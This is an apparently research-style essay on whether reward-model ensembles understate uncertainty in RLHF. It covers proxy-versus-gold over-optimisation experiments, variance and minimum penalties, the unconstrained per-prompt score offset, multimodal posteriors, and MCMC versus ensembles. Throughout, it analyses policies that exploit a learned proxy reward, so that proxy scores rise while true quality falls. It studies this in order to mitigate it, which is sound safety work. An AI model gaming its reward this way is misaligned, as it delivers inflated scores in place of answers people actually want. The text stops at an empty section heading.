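# Reward-model ensembles and multimodal posteriors: do standard uncertainty estimates understate over-optimisation?

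## Reward models, over-optimisation and the ensemble penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. These judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so developers gather a limited number and train a second network, the *reward model*, to imitate them and score the remaining answers. Its scores only estimate what people would have said, and a language model trained hard to raise them tends to produce answers whose scores are too high. The scores keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse, which researchers call *over-optimisation*.

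One common defence against over-optimisation is to train several reward models and lower a response's score when they disagree about it. This helps only to the extent that the disagreement reflects the uncertainty about the true reward given the data. It may understate that uncertainty, because the models usually start from the same pretrained network and train on the same comparisons, and so may all settle on one explanation of the data when quite different explanations fit about as well. The penalty would then be too small, perhaps on the responses where it is most needed. A sampling method that moved between the explanations might identify those responses more reliably.

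### Fitting a reward model and optimising against it

An annotator sees a prompt $x$ with two responses and marks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, converts two scores into the probability of that choice:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response that scores 3 higher than the other has about a 95% chance. To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust the weights to minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $y^+$ is the response the annotator preferred and $y^-$ is the other. The loss on a comparison is about 0.05 when the model scores the preferred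 response 3 higher, and about 3.05 when it scores it 3 lower.

The reward models trained in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) predicted only 60 to 75% of validation comparisons correctly, roughly the rate at which human annotators agree with one another.

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-$n$ selection, which draws $n$ responses from the language model (the *policy*), scores them all, and returns the highest scorer without changing any weights. A larger $n$ means harder optimisation. Researchers measure how hard by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution has moved from another, in units called nats. For best-of-$n$, the divergence from the original policy is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 4.5 nats at $n = 256$. Because this bound grows logarithmically, reaching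 larger divergences takes many more responses. Coste and colleagues stopped at 12,500 responses per prompt, about 8.4 nats, which took some 700 GPU-hours to generate and score.

Reinforcement learning changes the weights themselves. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) repeatedly samples responses, scores them, and shifts the policy a little towards whatever scored well. Left alone, the policy can drift a long way, so the usual objective subtracts a penalty for distance from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

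$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \kappa\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The best policy under this objective has a closed form, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\kappa}$, which is the original policy $\pi_0$ reweighted exponentially by reward. A large $\kappa$ keeps $\pi^*$ close to $\pi_0$.

The KL penalty does not depend on whether the reward model is right about a given response. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) criticises relying on the KL penalty alone for this reason, arguing that a policy should move away from its starting point wherever the improvement is certain. This requires a penalty that varies with the uncertainty of the reward.

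### The proxy-and-gold experiment

Measuring over-optimisation requires comparing the learned reward with a trusted score, but asking people to judge every response at every stage of training is too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model and treated as the ground truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked both the *proxy reward*, which is the learned score being optimised, and the *gold reward*, which is the gold model's score.

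The proxy reward kept rising. The gold reward rose, peaked and fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients differ between the two methods, but in both, $\alpha$ governs the early climb and $\beta$ governs how soon the climb turns into a decline. As the proxies grew, $\beta$ shrank smoothly. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment out to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats, and the formula's prediction held.

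The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, with height $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, values chosen for easy arithmetic and not fitted to any experiment. The gold reward then peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 responses per prompt. At 60,000 responses, more than forty times as many, $d$ is 3.16 and the gold reward has fallen to 1.16.

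Gold scores on single prompts are much more erratic than the averages. One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten samples, a small proxy chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From a hundred, it chose a sentence about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it chose a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55.

Gao and colleagues also interpret the two coefficients. They attribute some of the shortfall to ordinary noise, since picking the highest of many noisy scores also selects for noise. If the noise is normally distributed and independent of quality, this slows the rise of the gold reward but cannot make it fall. They attribute the fall, and so most of the $\beta$ term, to responses unlike those the reward model trained on, where a pattern such as "longer answers are better" no longer holds. If they are right,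 an uncertainty penalty needs to shrink $\beta$ by lowering the reward where the proxy is extrapolating. The KL penalty did not shrink $\beta$ in their runs. At any given distance from the starting policy, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty, which worked like early stopping. They add that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used the same basic design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters to test how much additional preference data helps. The best attainable gold reward grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%, so more labelling helps only modestly.

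Gold reward does not always fall during over-optimisation; the term also covers cases where it levels off. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small current models by reinforcement learning with an ordinary KL penalty and found that 41 to 66% of the final proxy gain was not matched by gold reward. Gold reward levelled off and then stayed roughly flat. They credit the KL penalty, and an exploratory run with a looser penalty showed a larger but still small drop. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observed the full rise and fall with a different kind of proxy, a language model grading answers against written criteria. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined while the proxy score climbed to 72%. Refreshing the reward model during training does not reliably prevent over-optimisation. In *Efficiently Aligning Language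 Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), over-optimisation of a reward model with a single numerical output set in within 200 training steps after every update.

### Posteriors, modes and ensembles

A single reward model gives one score per response and no sign of how far to trust it. Bayesian statistics has a standard account of what is missing. Start with a *prior*, a probability for each candidate reward function before any data arrive. Multiply it by the probability that the candidate assigns to the comparisons $D$ that annotators actually made, then rescale so that the total is one. The result is the *posterior over reward functions*:

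$$p(r \mid D) \;\propto\; p(r) \prod_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-) \in D} \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

The data determine a response's score only to the extent that the probable candidate reward models agree on it, so an uncertainty penalty should measure how much they disagree.

The training loss is the negative logarithm of the product in this formula, divided by the number of comparisons. So, ignoring the prior, low loss means high posterior probability. A *mode* is a separate peak of the posterior. A *basin* is a low-loss region of weight space within which an optimiser settles. Many peaks in weight space are trivial, because swapping two hidden units of a network, along with their connections, changes the weights but not any score. Only *function modes*, which are peaks that give different rewards, can affect a penalty.

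Suppose that in some dataset the longer answers are also the better-sourced ones. A reward function that rewards length and one that rewards sources will both predict the annotators' choices, but they will score a long answer with no sources differently. The two functions may be separate peaks in the posterior, or they could be the ends of a single ridge of blends that all fit equally well.

An *ensemble* is an approximation to the posterior that takes relatively little computation. Developers train several reward models on the same data with different random seeds and treat them as draws from the posterior. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes the reward for a response as having a distribution, which ensemble members and posterior samples both approximate. The quality of the approximation depends heavily on what the seeds change.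 Coste and colleagues used *fine-tune ensembles*, in which the seeds change only the initial values of the scoring layer and the order of the training data, and the rest of each model starts from the same pretrained network. Eisenstein and colleagues also built *pretrain ensembles*, whose members start from networks pretrained with different seeds, which takes far more computation.

*Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) draws samples from a posterior by a guided random walk. The basic algorithm proposes a small change to the current reward function. It accepts the change if the posterior probability goes up, and otherwise accepts it with probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior probability to the old. Over a long enough run, the share of time the chain spends in each region matches the posterior probability there, whereas the share of ensemble members in a region is not guaranteed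 to match it.

"Long enough" can be a very long time, because a chain that moves in small steps has to cross a region of low probability to get from one mode to another. A point in that region that is $e^{20}$ times less probable than the peak gets about one visit for every 500 million at the peak. *Mixing* is how well a chain moves through the whole posterior, including between modes. A chain that mixes badly can stay in one mode, and it then has the same defect as an ensemble whose members all sit in one basin.

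### Three ways to combine the scores

Given $k$ reward models with scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ for a response, Coste and colleagues compare three rules for the reward that the policy should receive:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{min}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{pen}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \big(R_i - R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2$$

Taking the mean of the members' scores adds no caution, so one member with a wildly inflated score can still give a bad response a high reward. Taking the minimum, which Coste and colleagues call worst-case optimisation, is safe as long as at least one member does not overrate the response, but it is so conservative that it can reduce performance. Subtracting $\lambda$ times the variance from the mean, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimisation, is a compromise between the two that requires choosing $\lambda$.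 Eisenstein and colleagues use a similar rule that subtracts the standard deviation instead, and Hahami and colleagues derive all three of Coste's rules from one expression.

Suppose four members of a five-model ensemble give a suspect response 2 and the fifth gives it −1, while all five give a dull but sound response 1. The suspect response has the higher mean, 1.4 against 1. The variance of its scores is 1.44, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ its penalised reward is 0.68, and the sound response wins under both the variance penalty and the minimum. If the fifth member also gives the suspect response 2, the penalty is zero and the suspect response scores 2 under all three rules. The variance penalty and the minimum can therefore help only when at least one member gives the suspect response a lower score.

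### The free constant and false disagreement

The reward models in an ensemble can also give the same response different scores even when they predict the same preferences. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding any amount $C(x)$ to the score of every response to prompt $x$ leaves the loss unchanged. Training therefore leaves $C(x)$ undetermined, and it can differ between reward models.

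With a single reward model, the constant $C(x)$ is harmless. Best-of-$n$ compares responses to the same prompt, so they all have the same constant. It also cancels from the formula for the best KL-penalised policy, because the formula rescales probabilities separately for each prompt. With several reward models, however, the constant causes problems. In the table below, models A and B score three responses, P, Q and S, to one prompt. The right-hand columns show the scores after 3 is added to each of B's, a change that preference data could not reveal.

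| Response | A | B | Variance | B plus 3 | Variance with the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2.25 |
| Q | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| S | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 6.25 |

All three responses have the same mean score as each other, both before and after the shift, so their ranking depends only on the variance. The penalty favours P, the one response on which A and B agree, before the shift, but afterwards it favours Q, on which they really disagree. Taking the minimum also fails after the shift, because B's scores are always higher than A's and the ensemble is equivalent to A alone.

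*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives the general form, splitting each score into true quality, an offset specific to the judge and prompt, and an error specific to the response. Averaged over responses, the measured variance between judges is the variance of the offsets plus the variance of the errors. In the table, the average variance rises from 0.67 to 2.92, and the whole increase of 2.25 comes from the offset. Putting the judges on a common overall scale does not remove the offset, because it varies from prompt to prompt. Gao and colleagues recentred each reward model once, which was enough for comparing proxies one at a time but would not be enough here.

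Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constant during training. They add a small multiple of $(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-))^2$ to the loss, which pulls the two scores in each pair towards opposite sides of zero. Subtracting each member's average score over a shared set of responses to the same prompt would have a similar effect after training.

MCMC does not avoid these problems. The data do not constrain $C(x)$, so its value varies across posterior samples as widely as the prior allows, and a sampler that explores more thoroughly will show more of this meaningless variance. A finding that MCMC gives larger uncertainties than an ensemble means little until someone has checked that the constants were fixed in both.

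### Four claims

The suspicion about ensembles bundles together four claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

1. The posterior has function modes that matter. There are separate peaks, each with a worthwhile share of the probability, and they give different scores to responses that a policy reaches under optimisation.
2. Ensembles miss them. Reward models trained from one pretrained network settle in one basin, or in several basins that amount to the same reward function.
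3. The missed modes are where optimisation goes wrong. The bad responses that an over-optimised policy produces are ones that a missed mode would score low.
4. MCMC would find them, in networks of realistic size and at a price that someone would pay.

The third claim fails if the annotators' labels or the pretraining data push every plausible reward function towards the same mistake. Even in a perfect sample of the posterior, the reward functions would then agree on the wrong answer. The penalty could still be too small in that case, but enlarging it would not stop the over-optimisation. If only the fourth claim fails, the problem has been correctly diagnosed but the proposed remedy is wrong, and a more varied ensemble might do better than a random walk. No known study tests all four claims together on a language reward model. The evidence comes from work on one or two claims at a time, much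 of it on small problems or on networks that are not reward models.

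## When a reward posterior has several modes, and what missing one does to the penalty

Some reward models have a posterior with exactly one mode. Suppose that a frozen language model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers $\phi(x,y)$, its features, and that the score is a weighted sum of them, $r(x,y) = \theta \cdot \phi(x,y)$. Training adjusts only the weights $\theta$. Let $d_i$ be the features of the preferred response in comparison $i$ minus those of the rejected one, and give each weight a Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$. Up to a constant, the log posterior is

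$$\log p(\theta \mid D) = \sum_i \log \sigma(\theta \cdot d_i) - \frac{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}{2\tau^2}$$

*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) uses a likelihood of this linear form to estimate students' abilities from paired comparisons. The second derivative of $\log \sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, which is negative for every $z$, so the matrix of second derivatives of the log posterior is

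$$-\sum_i \sigma(\theta \cdot d_i)\big(1-\sigma(\theta \cdot d_i)\big)\, d_i d_i^\top - \frac{1}{\tau^2} I$$

Each comparison bends the log posterior downwards along $d_i$ and leaves it straight in the perpendicular directions, while the prior bends it downwards in every direction. The log posterior therefore bends downwards everywhere, which makes the posterior *log-concave*. It has only one peak, because a straight path between two peaks would have to bend upwards somewhere to dip and rise again.

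*Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) proves the same for a family of comparison models with one free score per item, including models in which the annotator gives a graded judgement rather than just picking a winner. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes that the posterior's peak is the maximum-likelihood fit with a penalty on squared weights, which machine-learning practitioners know as weight decay.

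### Uncertainty without a second mode

An ensemble can still understate uncertainty on this model. Because the posterior has one peak, every seed trained to convergence under the same weight decay reaches the same weights. The members then agree about every response, so the uncertainty penalty is zero even though the posterior variance is positive. The members disagree only if training stops early.

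The gap can be large. Suppose that, for the annotators who favoured answers that were both long and well sourced, the preferred answer in every comparison is one unit longer and one unit better sourced, so $d_i = (1,1)$. The data then constrain only the sum $\theta_1 + \theta_2$. The difference $\theta_1 - \theta_2$ keeps its prior variance of $2\tau^2$ however many comparisons are collected. A long answer with no sources scores $\theta_1$, which is half the sum plus half the difference, so the variance of its score never falls below $\tau^2/2$.

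The posterior here is a ridge, and the line along its top is a *flat direction*: the weights can move along it without changing the fit. Gradient descent without weight decay never moves them that way, since every gradient is a multiple of $(1,1)$. Each ensemble member therefore keeps its initial difference between the two weights, and members that start from identical weights show no disagreement about that difference. The prompt constant $C(x)$ is another flat direction.

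An ensemble can therefore understate uncertainty without having missed a mode. A sampler that explores only around one peak can follow a ridge, given time, but reaching a second peak requires a sampler that can cross the gap between them.

### Where several modes come from

The log-concavity proof fails when training also adjusts the layers that produce the features, because the score is then no longer linear in the weights. Many of the extra modes are copies produced by swapping hidden units. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 orderings, and *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Rochussen, 2024) describes posteriors with factorially many identically shaped modes.

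Networks built from rectified linear units, which pass positive inputs through and block negative ones, also have a scaling symmetry. Doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged. This produces a continuous curve of equivalent networks and no new peaks. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, prove that one rescaling of a network has the smallest sum of squared weights, so a Gaussian prior has its highest density at one point on the curve. The small networks they trained with weight decay never reached that point.

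Laurent and colleagues also looked for modes that differ in function. They trained 1,000 image classifiers from separate random starts and measured the disagreement between pairs by mutual information, which is zero when two networks make identical predictions. They found no near-duplicates. A pair's disagreement on familiar images did not predict its disagreement on unfamiliar ones, so agreement on validation data is a poor guide to agreement elsewhere. Another test used dropout, which makes variants of a trained network by switching off random units. On unfamiliar images, mutual information was 0.096 for variants of a single network and 0.770 for variants of ten independently trained networks.

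That is good evidence that independent training runs find different functions. It is weaker evidence about the posterior, because Laurent and colleagues approximated the posterior with the 1,000 trained networks, which assumes that training reaches each mode in proportion to its posterior probability. *On permutation symmetries in Bayesian neural network posteriors* (2023) also suggests that the peaks may not be separate. It reports that after the hidden units of two approximate solutions are reordered to match, every point on the straight line between them is still a good approximation. Two networks can therefore disagree on unfamiliar inputs and still belong to one broad region. Their disagreement adds the same penalty whether they sit in one region or on separate peaks, but a connected region is much easier to sample.

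Several modes can also arise when the likelihood passes through planning. In inverse reinforcement learning, the data are an expert's actions, and the learner infers the reward that would explain them. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a standard model in which the expert takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a)}$. Here $Q^*$ is the total future reward from taking $a$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $\alpha$ is how reliably the expert picks the best action. The log-likelihood of one action is

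$$\alpha Q^*(s,a) - \log \sum_{a'} e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a')}$$

For a fixed plan, future reward is linear in the reward function. $Q^*$ is the future reward under the best plan, so it is a maximum of linear functions and therefore convex. This makes the first term convex and the second concave, and their sum can have several peaks. In the linear Bradley-Terry model, the corresponding first term is linear, which is why the proof works there.

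Bajgar and colleagues show this kind of ambiguity on a three-by-three grid, where an expert walks around an unsafe square to a final square worth 10. Their samples include both positive and mildly negative rewards for the final square. The negative values occur only when other squares are negative too, because an expert might head for the exit to escape a world where every square is unpleasant. These two explanations are very different, but the rewards could change gradually from one to the other without crossing a gap. An approximation that needed less computation, because it fixed the $Q$-values at a single estimate, gave posteriors about four times narrower for some squares. It made the true rewards of both the goal and the unsafe square look extremely improbable, so here too false confidence arose without a missed mode.

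A reward posterior can have a single mode even when the likelihood depends on planning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) shows that finding the most probable reward is a convex problem if the prior is Gaussian and the optimal policy is fully observed. Each optimal action then gives a linear inequality on the rewards, and a Gaussian truncated by linear inequalities still has one peak. Learning from pairwise preferences avoids the planning step, as *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes when discussing how much computation the likelihood requires. A language reward model scores each response directly, so planning is not a reason to expect several modes in its posterior.

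Multiple modes are more likely to come from raters who want different things. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) considers a robot that must put a banana on one of three shelves, where users disagree about which shelf is right. It models the data as coming from $M$ reward functions in unknown proportions. The likelihood of an answer is then a weighted sum of its likelihoods under each reward function, and the logarithm of such a sum need not be concave. Each mode also appears in $M!$ equivalent copies, one for each way of labelling the reward functions.

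Pairwise comparisons may be unable to separate the groups. If half of the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, as it would if all raters were indifferent. Myers and colleagues therefore collect rankings, relying on a theorem that two groups can in general be told apart once raters rank six items per query.

Disagreement among raters does not produce several posterior modes when the model allows only one reward function. In a toy problem with four groups of annotators, *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) found that standard RLHF averaged over them. The posterior can also fail to show such a division. In *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations*, Yao, Vehtari and Gelman (2020) draw two-thirds of their data from around 5 and the rest from around −5, then fit a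 single normal distribution. The posterior for its centre has one narrow peak near 5/3, where there is hardly any data. Likewise, if 60% of raters prefer one response to another, a single reward function learns a score difference of about 0.4, and the posterior narrows around that value as comparisons accumulate. Even a perfect MCMC sampler would find no second mode, because the disagreement is between people and the posterior describes uncertainty about one function.

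Even modes that represent different functions matter only if they hold a non-negligible share of the probability. If two modes have equal prior probability and equally broad peaks, the odds between them after $N$ comparisons are $e^{N\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in their average loss. With 50,000 comparisons and a difference of 0.001, the odds are $e^{50}$. To hold the odds at 4 to 1, the losses must differ by less than 0.00003. A broader peak can compensate for a worse fit, but any two given peaks would still be closely balanced only by coincidence. In a two-peak example from Yao and colleagues, one peak holds all but about a millionth of the probability with only 100 data points.

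Function modes that survive a large dataset must therefore fit the training comparisons almost equally well, so they can differ mainly on responses unlike the training data. This is consistent with Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that reward models with nearly equal validation accuracy give different rewards once a policy is optimised against one of them. A single missed mode with a weight of 0.2 is thus a rather special case, though it is useful for arithmetic.

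### Variance within modes and between them

Suppose the posterior has modes with weights $w_j$, and that in mode $j$ a response's score has mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $s_j$. The overall mean is $\mu = \sum_j w_j \mu_j$. For a reward function drawn from mode $j$, the deviation from the overall mean splits into two parts:

$$r - \mu = (r - \mu_j) + (\mu_j - \mu)$$

Square both sides and average. The cross term vanishes, because $r - \mu_j$ averages to zero within each mode, which leaves

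$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \underbrace{\sum_j w_j s_j^2}_{\text{within modes}} + \underbrace{\sum_j w_j (\mu_j - \mu)^2}_{\text{between modes}}$$

A suspect response might score 2 on average in a mode of weight 0.8 and −3 in a mode of weight 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both. The mean over both modes is $0.8 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 3 = 1.0$. The within-mode variance is 0.09 and the between-mode variance is $0.8 \times 1^2 + 0.2 \times 4^2 = 4$, for a total of 4.09. An ensemble confined to the first mode gives a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.09. Its mean is too high and its variance too low, and both errors favour the response.

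With $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalised reward is $1.0 - 2.045 = -1.045$ under the full posterior and $2 - 0.045 = 1.955$ under the first mode alone. Subtracting one standard deviation instead gives −1.02 and 1.70. A dull response that scores 1 in both modes with the same spread has a penalised reward of 0.955. It beats the suspect response by 2 under the full posterior but loses to it by 1 under the ensemble confined to the first mode.

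If a missed mode of weight $w$ scores the response lower by $\delta$, and the spread within the two modes is equal, the penalised reward is too high by

$$w\delta + \lambda w(1-w)\delta^2$$

In the example this is $1 + 2 = 3$. The $w\delta$ term comes from the mean, so raising $\lambda$ on the confined ensemble does not correct it. Raising $\lambda$ hardly helps with the variance either, because with a variance of 0.09, $\lambda$ would have to be about 34 to bring the suspect response down to −1.045, and a penalty that large would lower the scores for harmless variation everywhere else.

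A single broad peak with mean 1.0 and variance 4.09 would receive the same variance penalty as the two-mode posterior, because the penalty depends on the variance and not on whether the posterior has separate peaks.

### The chance of missing a mode

If the $K$ ensemble members were independent draws from the posterior, they would all miss a mode of weight $w$ with probability $(1-w)^K$.

| Weight of the mode | Chance that 5 members miss it | Members needed to cut the chance to 5% |
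|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 14 |
| 0.05 | 0.77 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 299 |

Each mode is a complete reward function, so an ensemble that misses one misses it on every prompt, and the error does not average out over a training run. A five-member ensemble has about a one-in-three chance of containing no member from a mode of weight 0.2.

Rare modes are easy to miss, but finding them changes the penalised reward less. If the low-scoring mode has weight 0.05 instead of 0.2, the suspect response has a mean of 1.75 and a variance of about 1.28, for a penalised reward of 1.11 at $\lambda = 0.5$. That is still higher than the dull response's 0.955, so even a perfect sampler would not have prevented the choice. Small modes could still matter together if each gave a low score to a different kind of bad response. Five ensemble members can cover at most five of twenty such modes, and optimisation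 would tend to push the policy towards responses that the missed modes would have scored low.

The formula assumes that ensemble members are independent, but members trained from one starting point are not. If their shared start confines them all to one basin, the probability of missing the other modes is 1, regardless of the number of members or how much posterior mass those modes hold.

### Why training does not sample the posterior

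The posterior weight of a mode depends on the whole volume under its peak. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) states that the probability of drawing a sample from a given minimum is proportional to the integral of the posterior over the surrounding basin. A peak half as high as another but eight times as wide has four times the weight.

In *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023) analyse ensemble members that start at random and follow the gradient downhill. They prove that, in the long run, the share of members at each minimum equals the probability of starting in the region from which the gradient leads to it. The formula does not include the height or volume of the posterior peak. They conclude that deep ensembles, the standard kind with independent random starts,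 are not Bayesian in any commonly accepted sense.

Such an ensemble can overstate uncertainty as easily as understate it. If half of the starting points converge to the mode of weight 0.2, a large ensemble gives the suspect response a mean of −0.5 and a variance of 6.34. Its penalised reward at $\lambda = 0.5$ is then −3.67, far below the correct −1.045. If the mode's correct weight is only 0.01, the correct penalised reward is 1.78, and using the ensemble means rejecting a response that is very probably good, which lowers quality but does not cause over-optimisation.

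MCMC has the same defect when its chains fail to mix. Yao and colleagues ran eight chains on a small problem with one correct mode and one spurious mode, and four chains stayed in the spurious one. They warn that weighting such chains equally has no general justification. Their remedy, *stacking*, chooses weights so that the combined chains predict held-out data well, and they say there is no need to capture modes whose predictions are identical. This advice needs care for reward models, because two modes may predict held-out comparisons equally well and still differ on the responses that an optimised policy produces. In that case, held-out comparisons do not determine which mode deserves more weight on those responses.

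There is also evidence that training and the posterior agree rather well. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained between ten thousand and a million copies of small networks on two-class problems and counted how often each function appeared, treating networks that gave the same labels on a test set as the same function. They compared the counts with an estimate of the posterior for very wide networks. Although posterior probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, the functions that training found often were the ones with high posterior probability. Smaller differences remained and depended on settings such as batch size.

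This result weakens any general claim that optimisers ignore posterior mass. However, it transfers poorly to fine-tuned reward models, because Mingard and colleagues started every network from fresh random weights and compared functions on test data of the same kind as the training data. Members of a fine-tune ensemble share all their starting weights except the scoring layer, so the theorem of Wild and colleagues suggests that most of them will end up in the same minimum. But the theorem describes smooth descent, and the random order of training examples could push members apart. The next section covers measurements of how far apart such models end up.

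How much an ensemble loses by missing a mode also depends on the prior. Suppose the prior is a Gaussian centred on the pretrained weights, and another basin lies at distance 10 from the centre. With a standard deviation of 1, the prior multiplies that basin's probability by $e^{-50}$, so an ensemble that never visits it misses almost nothing. With a standard deviation of 10, the factor is about 0.6. The claim that fine-tune ensembles miss important modes therefore assumes that the prior should be broad enough to give those modes weight, and preference data alone cannot show whether it should.

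Replacing an ensemble with a correct sampler may change little if the number of samples stays small. Wild and colleagues ran 20 members on a toy loss with 2,000 minima, and 16 of them each settled in a minimum that no other member reached. The members settled in the same minima as before when the researchers added the random noise that would in theory make them sample the posterior, and also when they added a force that pushed the members apart. On eight standard regression datasets, no version was consistently better than the others.

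### A penalty that uses the whole distribution

The variance penalty uses only the mean and the variance of the scores. Hahami and colleagues derive a rule that uses their whole distribution $p$. They imagine an adversary who replaces $p$ with a less favourable distribution $q$ and pays $b$ times the KL divergence for the change. The effective reward is the worst result the adversary can produce:

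$$\tilde r = \min_q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_q[r] + b\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) \Big\}$$

To solve this, define the tilted distribution $q^* = p\, e^{-r/b} / Z$, where $Z = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/b}]$ makes the total one. Substituting $p = Z q^* e^{r/b}$ turns the expression in braces into $b\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*) - b \log Z$. The divergence is never negative and is zero at $q = q^*$, so

$$\tilde r = -b \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/b}\big]$$

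When $b$ is very large, the adversary can afford no change and $\tilde r$ is the mean. When $b$ approaches zero, changes are free and $\tilde r$ is the lowest score in the distribution, which for an ensemble is the minimum over its members. In between, expanding the logarithm gives

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2b} + \frac{m_3}{6b^2} - \cdots$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance and $m_3$ is the average cubed deviation from the mean. If the scores are Gaussian, the series stops after the variance, and the rule is the familiar variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2b)$. Hahami and colleagues suggest setting $b$ equal to the coefficient of the policy's KL penalty, so that $\lambda$ needs no separate tuning, though they note that the two coefficients do different jobs and need not match.

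The Gaussian assumption fails when the posterior has two modes. Hahami and colleagues illustrate this with a ten-member ensemble in which eight members score a suspect response high and two score it low. If the eight scores are 2 and the other two are −3, the mean is 1 and the variance is 4, and the two rules compare as follows.

| $b$ | Exact effective reward | Mean minus $\sigma^2/2b$ |
|---|---|---|
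| 10 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 1 | −1.42 | −1.00 |
| 0.25 | −2.60 | −7.00 |

At $b = 1$, the variance rule is too lenient because it doesn't account for the long tail on the low side. At $b = 0.25$, it gives −7, which is below every member's score, so no weighted average of the ten scores could be that low. Neither rule recovers a mode that has no member in the ensemble.

Small ensembles also estimate the variance badly. For Gaussian scores, the relative error of the estimate is $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$, which Hahami and colleagues put at about 71% for five members. Five independent draws from the two-mode example, ignoring the spread within each mode, have a similar relative error of 74%, but a third of such ensembles show no disagreement at all, and most of the rest show more than the true amount. The exact formula is also biased at small $K$ and is too optimistic on average. Hahami and colleagues therefore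 recommend the variance rule as the default for ensembles of the usual size.

They also suggest that the variance penalty's success in practice shows that the scores in real ensembles are reasonably symmetric and have a single peak. That may be true of the ensembles, but it is weak evidence about the posterior, because an ensemble that had missed every mode but one would produce the same pattern.

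Bayesian inference does not require the caution that these rules share. Hahami and colleagues show that one standard way of averaging over the posterior instead gives $+b \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/b}]$, which rewards uncertainty. For the two-mode response with $b = 1$, this gives 1.82, above the mean of 1.0. A better posterior would prevent over-optimisation only if combined with a rule that penalises uncertainty.

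### When a missed mode does harm

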